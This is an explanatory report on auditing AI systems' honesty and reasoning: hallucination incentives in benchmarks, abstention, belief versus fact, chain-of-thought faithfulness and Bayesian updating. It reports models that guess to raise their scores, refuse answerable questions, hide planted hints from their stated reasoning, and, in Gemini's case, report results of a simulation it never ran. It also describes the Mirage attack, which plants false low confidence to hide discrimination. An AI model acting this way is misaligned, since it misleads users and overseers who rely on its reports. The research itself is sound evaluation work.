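Kalai and colleagues examined ten leading benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. The sample is small, but developers compete on these benchmarks.

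*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini is less reliable. It answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

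The 2025 paper suggests adding to each question an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, together with the penalty for mistakes. (It gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) It recommends doing this in the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate test of hallucination. Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer, because cautious and bold models are each better for some purposes, and a model that is told the threshold can adjust to it.

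An auditor can use this to check a system's confidence without asking it for a percentage. The auditor asks the system the same questions at several confidence thresholds and counts the right and wrong answers at each. If the system answers only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, more than a fraction *t* of its answers should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

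The 2026 article tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced both wrong and right answers, so every model's accuracy fell. When the question included the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

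Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. They declined more as the threshold rose, but not enough. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although it had been told that answering was worthwhile only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

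The argument about incentives proves that guessing is the best strategy on most benchmarks, and the experiment shows that a useful safeguard can make a model look worse, but neither shows how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Developers choose their own training rewards and are free to penalise errors there, however public rankings score them. The negative scores also suggest that telling a model the rules is not enough if it is overconfident about what it knows.

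### Accuracy and errors in current models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

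In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported that only three leading models scored above zero. The best models do much better on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. The table separates right answers from wrong ones, with some figures calculated from the published scores and rates.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
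|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 36% |

The two versions are not directly comparable, but the improvement is probably larger than it looks because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Some of the improvement came before the change, as the highest accuracy on the older version had reached 57% by April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis.

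Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 to Claude's 46. Which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With no penalty, Claude leads 68 to 59. If the same answers were scored with a penalty of 3 per error, Gemini would get about 45 and Claude about 2. At a penalty of 9, Gemini would get about 18 and Claude roughly −130. Claude might decline more often if the question stated such a penalty, so these figures describe its default behaviour, not what it is capable of.

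The published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and works out at about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. A model that answered 100 questions and got 99 right would have a rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The lowest published rate, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, therefore means little without that model's accuracy.

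This measure has nevertheless begun to change the incentives. Raschka, who writes about language models, notes that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' general ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the rest earns 6 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. If it guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 right, it earns 7 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination, so guessing lowers its total from 11 points to 7. On most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, the same guesses would have raised its score.

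The questions in AA-Omniscience have answers. A system should also decline questions that have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of such questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason at length worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training.

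*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to report when it is not. This fits the argument about incentives, because training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for objecting to the question. Both studies date from 2025, and the later gains on AA-Omniscience do not show whether newer models have improved here, since a model can learn to decline obscure questions and still accept a false premise.

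### Needless refusal

A system could satisfy a rule that counted only wrong answers by declining every question. Such a system would be useless, and the harm would fall mainly on people with no good alternative, such as those in court without a lawyer.

Whether a refusal is needless depends on the confidence threshold *t*. Declining at 80% confidence is a mistake if *t* is 0.75 but correct if *t* is 0.9. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment lowered accuracy, which means it withheld some right answers. That was worthwhile when wrong answers were heavily penalized, but a user who wanted a best guess would have been worse off.

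Gemini 4 Carbon did not give a full answer to about 36% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, and the benchmark's ordinary results cannot show how many of those it could have answered. An auditor could find out by requiring the system to answer the questions it had declined. Suppose it declined 40 and gets 34 of them right when required to answer. That is 85%, so at a threshold of 0.75 it was far too cautious. If it gets only 8 right, most of the refusals were justified. As with calibration, the auditor should check subjects and groups of users separately, since a system might almost always decline certain people's requests.

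### False uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could use abstention to discriminate. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loan applications and declines to decide when its confidence is low. If the bank wants to avoid lending in a certain district, it can train the model to have low confidence on applications from there. The applicants face delays or never get a loan, and the bank can defend the model's abstentions as proper caution.

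The researchers built an attack of this kind, called Mirage, which lowers a model's confidence on chosen inputs. Their defence, which Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) summarises, includes a calibration test on a reference dataset. If the model gives 60% confidence to its predictions for applicants from the district, and 95% of those predictions are right, someone may have suppressed its confidence.

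The second part of the defence stops the bank from showing the auditor invented confidence figures, or figures from a different model. It requires the bank to prove that the figures came from the model it has deployed. The bank does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, so the model itself stays secret.

This is a good answer to fabricated figures, but the calibration test depends heavily on the reference data. The data must include enough people from the group the bank is targeting, and the auditor may not know in advance which group that is. The data must also record the right answers, which is difficult for loans because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a bank that has avoided a district for years will have few loan outcomes from it.

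The test also detects only confidence that is too low for the model's accuracy. A bank could instead leave the district out of its training data, so that the model predicted badly there. Its 60% confidence would then match a 60% success rate, and the model would pass even though the bank had chosen to create the uncertainty. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare how often the model declines each group and ask why the bank had not collected better data.

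## Sound reasoning: telling kinds of claim apart and giving the real reasons

When a system answers a question, it usually gives reasons, and users rely on them to decide whether to believe the answer. A requirement to "reason soundly" includes at least three demands: the system's conclusions should follow from its premises; it should distinguish between fact, inference, opinion and speculation; and the reasons it states should be the ones that produced the answer.

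A system can fail any one of these and meet the other two. Suppose a lawyer tells a research tool that a client was injured on a flight three years ago, and asks whether the client can still sue. The time limit is two years, with no exceptions.

- "The limit is two years and the injury was three years ago, so she can still sue." The conclusion doesn't follow.
- "The limit is two years and the injury was three years ago, so she is too late. The airline will offer her a settlement anyway." The argument is valid, but the last sentence presents speculation as fact.
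- "The limit is two years and the injury was three years ago, so she is too late." This looks flawless. But the lawyer had mentioned that a colleague thought the claim was too late, and the tool would have argued the opposite if the colleague had thought the opposite.

### Whether conclusions follow

An auditor can read an answer and check whether its conclusion follows from the stated premises. A program can do this for formal logic and much of mathematics, but checking ordinary prose usually requires an expert.

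Another method is to ask related questions separately and compare the answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that leading models may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". An auditor can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong without knowing anything about X or Y. Coherence tests apply the same idea to degrees of confidence.

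Passing such tests is not enough, because a model can be consistently wrong and a valid argument can start from false premises. For example, a lawyer could have built a valid argument on the invented *Varghese* case.

### Fact, belief and speculation

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google say that AI systems should distinguish reliably between established fact, logical inference, subjective opinion and speculation. A system should also be able to explain why experts disagree, and to recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal minority disputes it. They say that current models often confuse these categories, citing research led by Mirac Suzgun at Stanford.

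*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 statements, half true and half false. Some tasks test whether a model can tell if a statement is true. Others attribute the statement to the user ("I believe that...") or to someone else ("Mary believes that...") and test whether the model can tell that the person believes it. A third group tests what follows from the word "knows". For example, if James knows that Mary knows something, it must be true, because nobody can know a falsehood. The 15 models tested in this first version of the paper confirmed that the user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% when it was false.

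The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were right about 91% of the time on whether a statement was true, but were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6%. When the belief belonged to someone else, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, so they could handle the idea of a false belief.

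The researcher James Zou gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering. Zou thinks this matters in medicine and similar fields, because helping someone involves understanding what they believe.

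A retest suggests that much of the problem comes from models misreading the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the first-person task to ten open models, including four from the recent Qwen 3.5 family, and varied the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

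Nguyen and Salim found that when asked whether a user believed a claim, the models often checked whether the claim was true instead. On false claims, the models were right 25% of the time when they mainly checked the facts in their written reasoning and 76% of the time otherwise. Telling them not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe" and three similar verbs, while telling them to check lowered it to 37%. The models could therefore usually separate belief from fact when the prompt made the task clear. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

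Forbidding fact-checking would be a poor remedy in a real product because a user with a false belief usually needs a correction. A good reply would acknowledge the belief and then correct it, but the test allows only the answers "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable".

Some evidence on newer closed models comes from a different test, in which they must work out who believes what in a given situation. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5 under strict marking, compared with 87.5 for people and 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023.

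None of these tests shows whether a system labels its own claims correctly, which is what Marchal and colleagues ask for. A model could pass KaBLE and still present a guess about a settlement as a fact. An auditor could test this directly by having experts sort the sentences in a sample of answers into the four categories, then comparing their labels with how the system presented each sentence. As with warnings, the auditor would need to count errors in both directions, because a system could avoid presenting speculation as fact by calling everything speculation. Experts would also disagree about some sentences, such as a well-supported inference that one of them regards as a fact, so it would make little sense to require the system to agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

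### Planting a hint

Many current models write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They can't observe every influence, but they can plant one and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
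2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which it does.

The best-known result from this method comes from Chen and colleagues in 2025. Young reports that in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

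Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 70% overall. This is weak evidence of progress, because DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, also scored higher this time, at 75%. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, though the model itself may also have changed.

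The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. In Young's main method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor's belief, and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table shows the models' acknowledgment rates for each kind of hint under each method.

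| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

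The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the main judge found that their reasoning relied on the professor's view in only about half of the cases. In the others, a model might mention that view in its chain of thought and then argue for the answer as if it had reached it independently. As with measures of confidence, the choice of method changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by keywords and seventh by the main method.

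The result also depends on which text the auditor reads. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the questions asked for a single option, so the models had little reason to mention anything else. Either way, a person who sees only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

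An agent may find a hint in an email or a file instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees and supplied evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as Slack messages. They looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the evidence.

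Among answers that matched the user's leanings, all 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also did so less often when the evidence was raw material. Telling the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information did not reliably help.

Some answers that matched the user's leanings without mentioning them may have matched by chance, with no influence to report. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's leanings only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the model received evidence of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases in which the model took a firm position without such evidence, but that does not show that the evidence caused each match.

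Training can make models mention hints more often, although mentioning a hint doesn't make the answer right. *CRoS* (2026) presents one such training method. In one of its examples, a hint led all seven models compared to change a correct answer of 1 to 0. The model trained with the new method made the same mistake but was more explicit that the hint had influenced it, so a reader could at least see why the answer was suspect.

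Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers plant, so a model could report all of those and still leave out others. The contradictory "Yes" answers that Arcuschin and colleagues found are evidence of unfaithful reasoning without any hint, because whatever led a model to say "Yes" both times is probably missing from the arguments it gave.

### Whether the process matters if the answers are reliable

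It isn't obvious that a regulator should care about a tool's reasons if its answers are nearly always right. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, supports this view. Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Marchal and colleagues apply the theory to AI in a footnote, suggesting that a system's outputs can be justified without any understanding on its part, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how.

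A regulator that tested only outcomes would also not have to choose between measures of faithfulness that give conflicting results. Explanations can also do harm. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which users placed misplaced confidence in a system merely because it provided an explanation.

The main objection is that good results under test conditions are weak evidence of good results under new conditions. Suppose a legal tool agrees with any opinion the user mentions. If it is tested by lawyers whose opinions are right 95% of the time, it will be right 95% of the time. If it is then used by people without a lawyer, whose opinions are right half the time, its accuracy will fall to 50%. The test results were correct, but someone who knew how the tool worked would have predicted the failure.

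A reliabilist can accept this, since the theory is about how reliable a process is, not one set of results. But the theory doesn't settle how broadly to describe the process. "Answering legal questions" might be 95% reliable, while "answering legal questions from people who are mistaken" is very unreliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a regulator faces a version of it when choosing test questions.

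The objection is a good reason to want to know how a system works, but a weaker reason to rely on the system's own explanation. The hint experiments suggest that the tool's chain of thought might never mention the user's opinion. Testers could better expose the flaw by repeating each question with a different opinion planted in it and checking whether the answer changes. That is also a test of outcomes, so part of the dispute is about how varied the tests should be, although even varied tests can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

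Marchal and colleagues add that outcome tests will fail if AI systems come to know more than people do, because nobody will be able to grade the answers. Evaluators would then have to judge the process behind the answers by qualities such as plausibility, testability and internal consistency. Plausibility and consistency seem poor substitutes, since a persuasive false argument can have both. Testability is more promising because testing a claim eventually produces an outcome to check. Marchal and colleagues also propose "falsifiability" as a standard for AI systems.

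When a decision affects someone who is entitled to the real reasons for it, the system must give those reasons as well as be reliable. The hiring model that Herrmann and Levinstein imagine might predict job performance well, but a rejected applicant could hardly contest its decision without knowing that race was the real reason. NIST's "Explanation Accuracy" principle addresses this kind of case. An auditor could test the stated reasons by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in details that suggest the applicant's race. If the decision changes and the stated reasons don't mention race, those reasons are false or incomplete. If the decision stays the same, the auditor has ruled out one hidden reason, but the stated ones could still be wrong.

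## Updating on evidence: coherence and Bayes' theorem

Suppose a research tool gives a client a 30% chance of winning in court, and the lawyer then tells it about a new witness. How far the estimate should move is partly a mathematical question. In probability theory, coherence is the rule for the probabilities a system gives at any one time, and conditionalisation is the rule for changing them when evidence arrives. Language models that write out their reasoning and can run code now follow both rules closely when a problem states all the relevant probabilities, but they do worse on open questions and over long interactions.

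### Coherence

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it will fail. Exactly one will happen, so the credences should sum to 1. If this person also treats the credences as fair prices, they will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bill passes, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it fails. The tickets cost $1.10 together and return exactly $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, like the one Goldstein built from a model's football forecasts. If the credences summed to 0.9, a bookmaker could make the same profit by buying both tickets from this person instead. No bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against someone whose credences obey the laws of probability.

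Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, turn three consequences of these laws into tests for language models:

- Normalisation: the probabilities of an event and of its opposite sum to 1.
- Monotonicity: an event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. Nvidia's share price is at least as likely to fall below $150 as below $140.
- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, so "at least 1,000 deaths" and "a death toll of four figures" should not differ.

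### Conditionalisation

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7 in favour of a claim. If some evidence is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 12 to 7, which is a credence of 12/19, or about 0.63. As a formula,

new credence = (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.63.

Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds. If a second, independent piece of evidence is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds end at 6 to 7 whichever piece comes first.

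A bookmaker can also profit from someone who plans to update in a way that departs from Bayes' theorem. Suppose Anna gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The overall probability of the evidence is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Suppose also that Anna would raise her probability for the claim only to 0.5 on seeing the evidence.

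1. The bookmaker sells Anna a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the evidence does not appear. By her present credences, the fair price is $63.16.
2. He also sells her a ticket that pays $13.16 if the evidence appears. At a probability of 0.38, the fair price is $5.
3. If the evidence appears, Anna now values the first ticket at $50, and he buys it back at that price. She loses $13.16 on it, collects $13.16 on the other, and is left $5 down, the price of the second ticket.
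4. If the evidence does not appear, she gets her refund on the first ticket and loses $5 on the second.

Anna loses $5 either way. If she planned to move too far instead of too little, the bookmaker could reverse the trades.

### Do the betting arguments work?

Critics point out that a person can refuse to bet, and that a language model has no money to lose. Defenders reply that the bets only expose a fault that is there anyway. Someone who would pay $1.10 for two tickets that together are certain to return $1 has put two different prices on the same thing.

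Another argument for coherence relies on accuracy rather than bets. Replacing credences of 0.6 that the bill passes and 0.5 that it fails with 0.55 and 0.45 improves the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the bill passes, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it fails. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. A similar argument supports conditionalisation, since no other plan for updating has a better expected Brier score when judged by a person's present credences.

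The betting argument for conditionalisation is more contested because it compares credences held at different times. The philosopher David Christensen compared a person whose credences change over time to a married couple who disagree. A bookmaker could profit by trading with each spouse, but that does not make either of them irrational. Separate conversations with a chatbot are similar, since the model usually can't see in one conversation what it said in another. Incoherence between them may be closer to a disagreement than to a contradiction. A regulator could still object to the incoherence, because the supplier sells a single product, and two doctors who ask the chatbot about the same patient need compatible answers.

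Coherence is also too strict in one respect, because full coherence requires a credence of 1 in every mathematical theorem, including those nobody has proved. It is too weak in another, because it allows someone to be 99% sure that the earth is flat, as long as they are 1% sure that it is not. Requiring a system to be coherent therefore does not ensure that it is well calibrated.

### Three ways to measure updating

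*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which compares how far a model's beliefs move with how far they should move given its own probabilities. For two rival claims, the expected change is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model finds the evidence under one claim than under the other. The observed change is the logarithm of the odds after the evidence minus the logarithm of the odds before. In the earlier example, the expected change is log 4, about 1.39. If the model moved only from 0.3 to 0.46, its odds would have doubled, and the observed change would be log 2, about 0.69.

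The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed changes over many cases. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that always updated by half as much as it should would still score a perfect 1. The slope of the line through the points would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1. The coefficient also doesn't test the model's own assessment of the evidence, so a model with absurd views about what supports what could score well.

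When a problem has an exact answer, researchers can measure the distance from it directly. Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

divergence = Σ *p* × log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the correct probability of each hypothesis and *q* is the model's. In one of their examples, the correct probabilities of two hypotheses were 0.967 and 0.033, and a model gave 0.643 and 0.357. The divergence is 0.967 × log(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × log(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32. A perfect match gives 0. The penalty is heaviest when a model practically rules out a hypothesis that is still open. This is a sensible choice, because a credence of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later.

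The Martingale Score (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a starting credence predicts the direction in which it will change. If it does, the updating is suspect, because someone who conditionalises cannot expect their credence to rise or fall on average. In the example, there is a 38% chance that the evidence appears and the credence rises to 0.632, and a 62% chance that it does not and the credence falls to 0.097. The average is 0.3, the starting credence. The test requires neither an exact answer nor an estimate of how likely the evidence was.

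To calculate the score, researchers collect a model's first and final credences on many questions and fit a straight line that predicts the change between the two based on the first. The score is the line's slope. The table gives an example with three questions.

| First credence | Final credence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | +0.15 |

The average first credence is 0.533 and the average change is 0.017. Multiplying each question's differences from these two averages and adding up the products gives 0.0633. The squared differences of the first credences from their average add up to 0.1267. High credences rose and low ones fell, and the score is 0.0633 / 0.1267 = 0.5, which means each extra 0.1 of starting credence predicts a change that is 0.05 higher.

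### Entrenchment or a timid first estimate

He and colleagues interpret a positive score as belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move further towards one's initial view whatever the evidence. But a positive score can also come from underconfident first estimates. Suppose that 95% of the claims to which a system first gave a probability of 0.8 were true, as were 20% of those to which it gave 0.3. If the system then weighed good evidence fairly, its estimates would move, on average, from 0.8 to about 0.95 and from 0.3 to about 0.2. It would score about 0.5 without any bias in how it treated the evidence. A person's own credences imply that their changes should average out to zero, but this holds across real questions only if those credences are calibrated.

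Accuracy can help separate the two explanations. If models were correcting underconfident first estimates, higher scores should go with better final forecasts. But on questions about future events, He and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be worse the further a score was from zero. When models reasoned step by step, a score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always saying 50%, while a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. Models whose final forecasts were that poor had little reason to grow more confident, so entrenchment is the likelier explanation there.

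The link is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. It is based on the absolute value of the score, which treats a tendency to retreat from one's first view the same as a tendency to entrench it. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for decisions on whether to accept academic papers, another subject they tested. In their data, reasoning also moved the estimates slightly closer to the truth on average, which pure entrenchment would not explain. Checking whether the first forecasts were calibrated would be a more direct test.

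### Separate conversations and a single one

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probability judgements were often incoherent, departing from the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Filbry and colleagues add to this earlier finding by comparing models' answers when related questions are asked in separate conversations and in the same one.

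They wrote 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of their three tests, and put them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers to more than half of the sets led to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and test. For example, Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

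Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. This fits Goldstein's concession that a model can avoid incoherence when it can see its earlier answers. After writing "50%" for a Democrat, it only has to subtract that from 100. This makes the two answers consistent but does not make either well founded.

The failure rates between conversations are high partly because the marking was strict. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest gap as a failure, because a bookmaker can exploit it by raising the stakes. They also sampled answers with some randomness, so the same question asked twice could have failed the test. Some of their paired descriptions are not quite equivalent, since a court can temporarily "block" a rule that it has not "struck down". But Gemini would fail even a test that allowed small gaps, because it gave a 35% chance of a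 Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an 88% chance of no blockade, which sum to 123%.

### Problems with exact answers

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two kinds of problem. One was the game Twenty Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. There is no official probability that an otter "lives in water", so they tested whether the model was consistent with itself, by asking it for such probabilities and checking whether its overall conclusions agreed with them.

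The other was an invented science called ProteinWorld. Each world had eight fictional proteins and six experiments, and the prompt gave the starting probability of each protein and how each experiment's results depended on the protein. A model chose an experiment, saw the result, and gave a new probability for every protein, up to six times. From the information in the prompt, the researchers could calculate the probabilities the model should have given. A standard formula gives them in the simple version, but no formula exists for the hard version, so one has to estimate them by simulation.

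They first tested five models with written reasoning switched off, and all five models' probabilities soon drifted far from the correct ones in both games. The figures of 0.643 and 0.357 in the divergence example came from Gemma 4 31B after a single experiment. Like other recent models, it often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability. The weaker models did little better than guessing. The errors also led to worse decisions. Every model ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than a program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments.

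Written reasoning removed most of the error in the three models that supported it. On the simple ProteinWorld problems, divergence was close to zero however many experiments a model had run, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal program. Gemma also gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033 in the earlier example. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or cases where a model reached its text limit before finishing. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with itself for up to ten questions.

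Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, where reasoning was not enough. The table shows the model's probabilities for four proteins after two experiments. The correct figures come from a simulation, and the last row is calculated from the published probabilities.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
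| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that the problem had no exact solution and that a simulation would help. It could not run one, but it described the procedure anyway and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it argued from averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right (second column of model answers). Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came very close to the right answer. Gemma 4 31B did not invent a simulation on this problem.

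The invented simulation is the more worrying failure for a user. Gemini understood the method and could have said that it couldn't carry it out. A reader who saw only "84.7%" would have had no reason to suspect that Gemini hadn't calculated it.

These results are encouraging but rest on small samples: 40 animals, 40 runs in five ProteinWorld worlds, and one model on the hard version. None of the models was among the leaders in October 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The same network went from large errors to near-exact answers when the researchers switched on its reasoning, so a test at one setting is weak evidence about a product that uses another.

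A supplier can also have an ordinary program do the updating instead of the model. In BED-LLM, a system for Twenty Questions and similar tasks, the model only estimates how likely each answer would be for each possible animal, and a program combines the estimates. Filbry and colleagues found that, with current reasoning models, this no longer gave a consistent advantage over prompting the model to do everything. However, it does leave a record of the probabilities at each step, which an auditor could inspect.

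### Open questions and long interactions

The results on open questions are less favourable. He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasts, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) rated how probable the proposition looked at each step of the reasoning.

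With step-by-step reasoning, the Martingale Score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect could grow over a long argument. Telling models to be critical of their first opinion lowered the average only from 0.075 to 0.072. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment overall. DeepSeek R1, trained to reason at length, was less prone to entrenchment than the other models.

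There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, GPT-4o, the rating model, was told to give its own probability "as an independent third-party observer", so the scores may partly reflect how it responds to a one-sided argument. Its ratings correlated well with those of other models and two people, but the people rated only about 20 problems each. Second, all three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment, so something other than entrenchment evidently affects the score.

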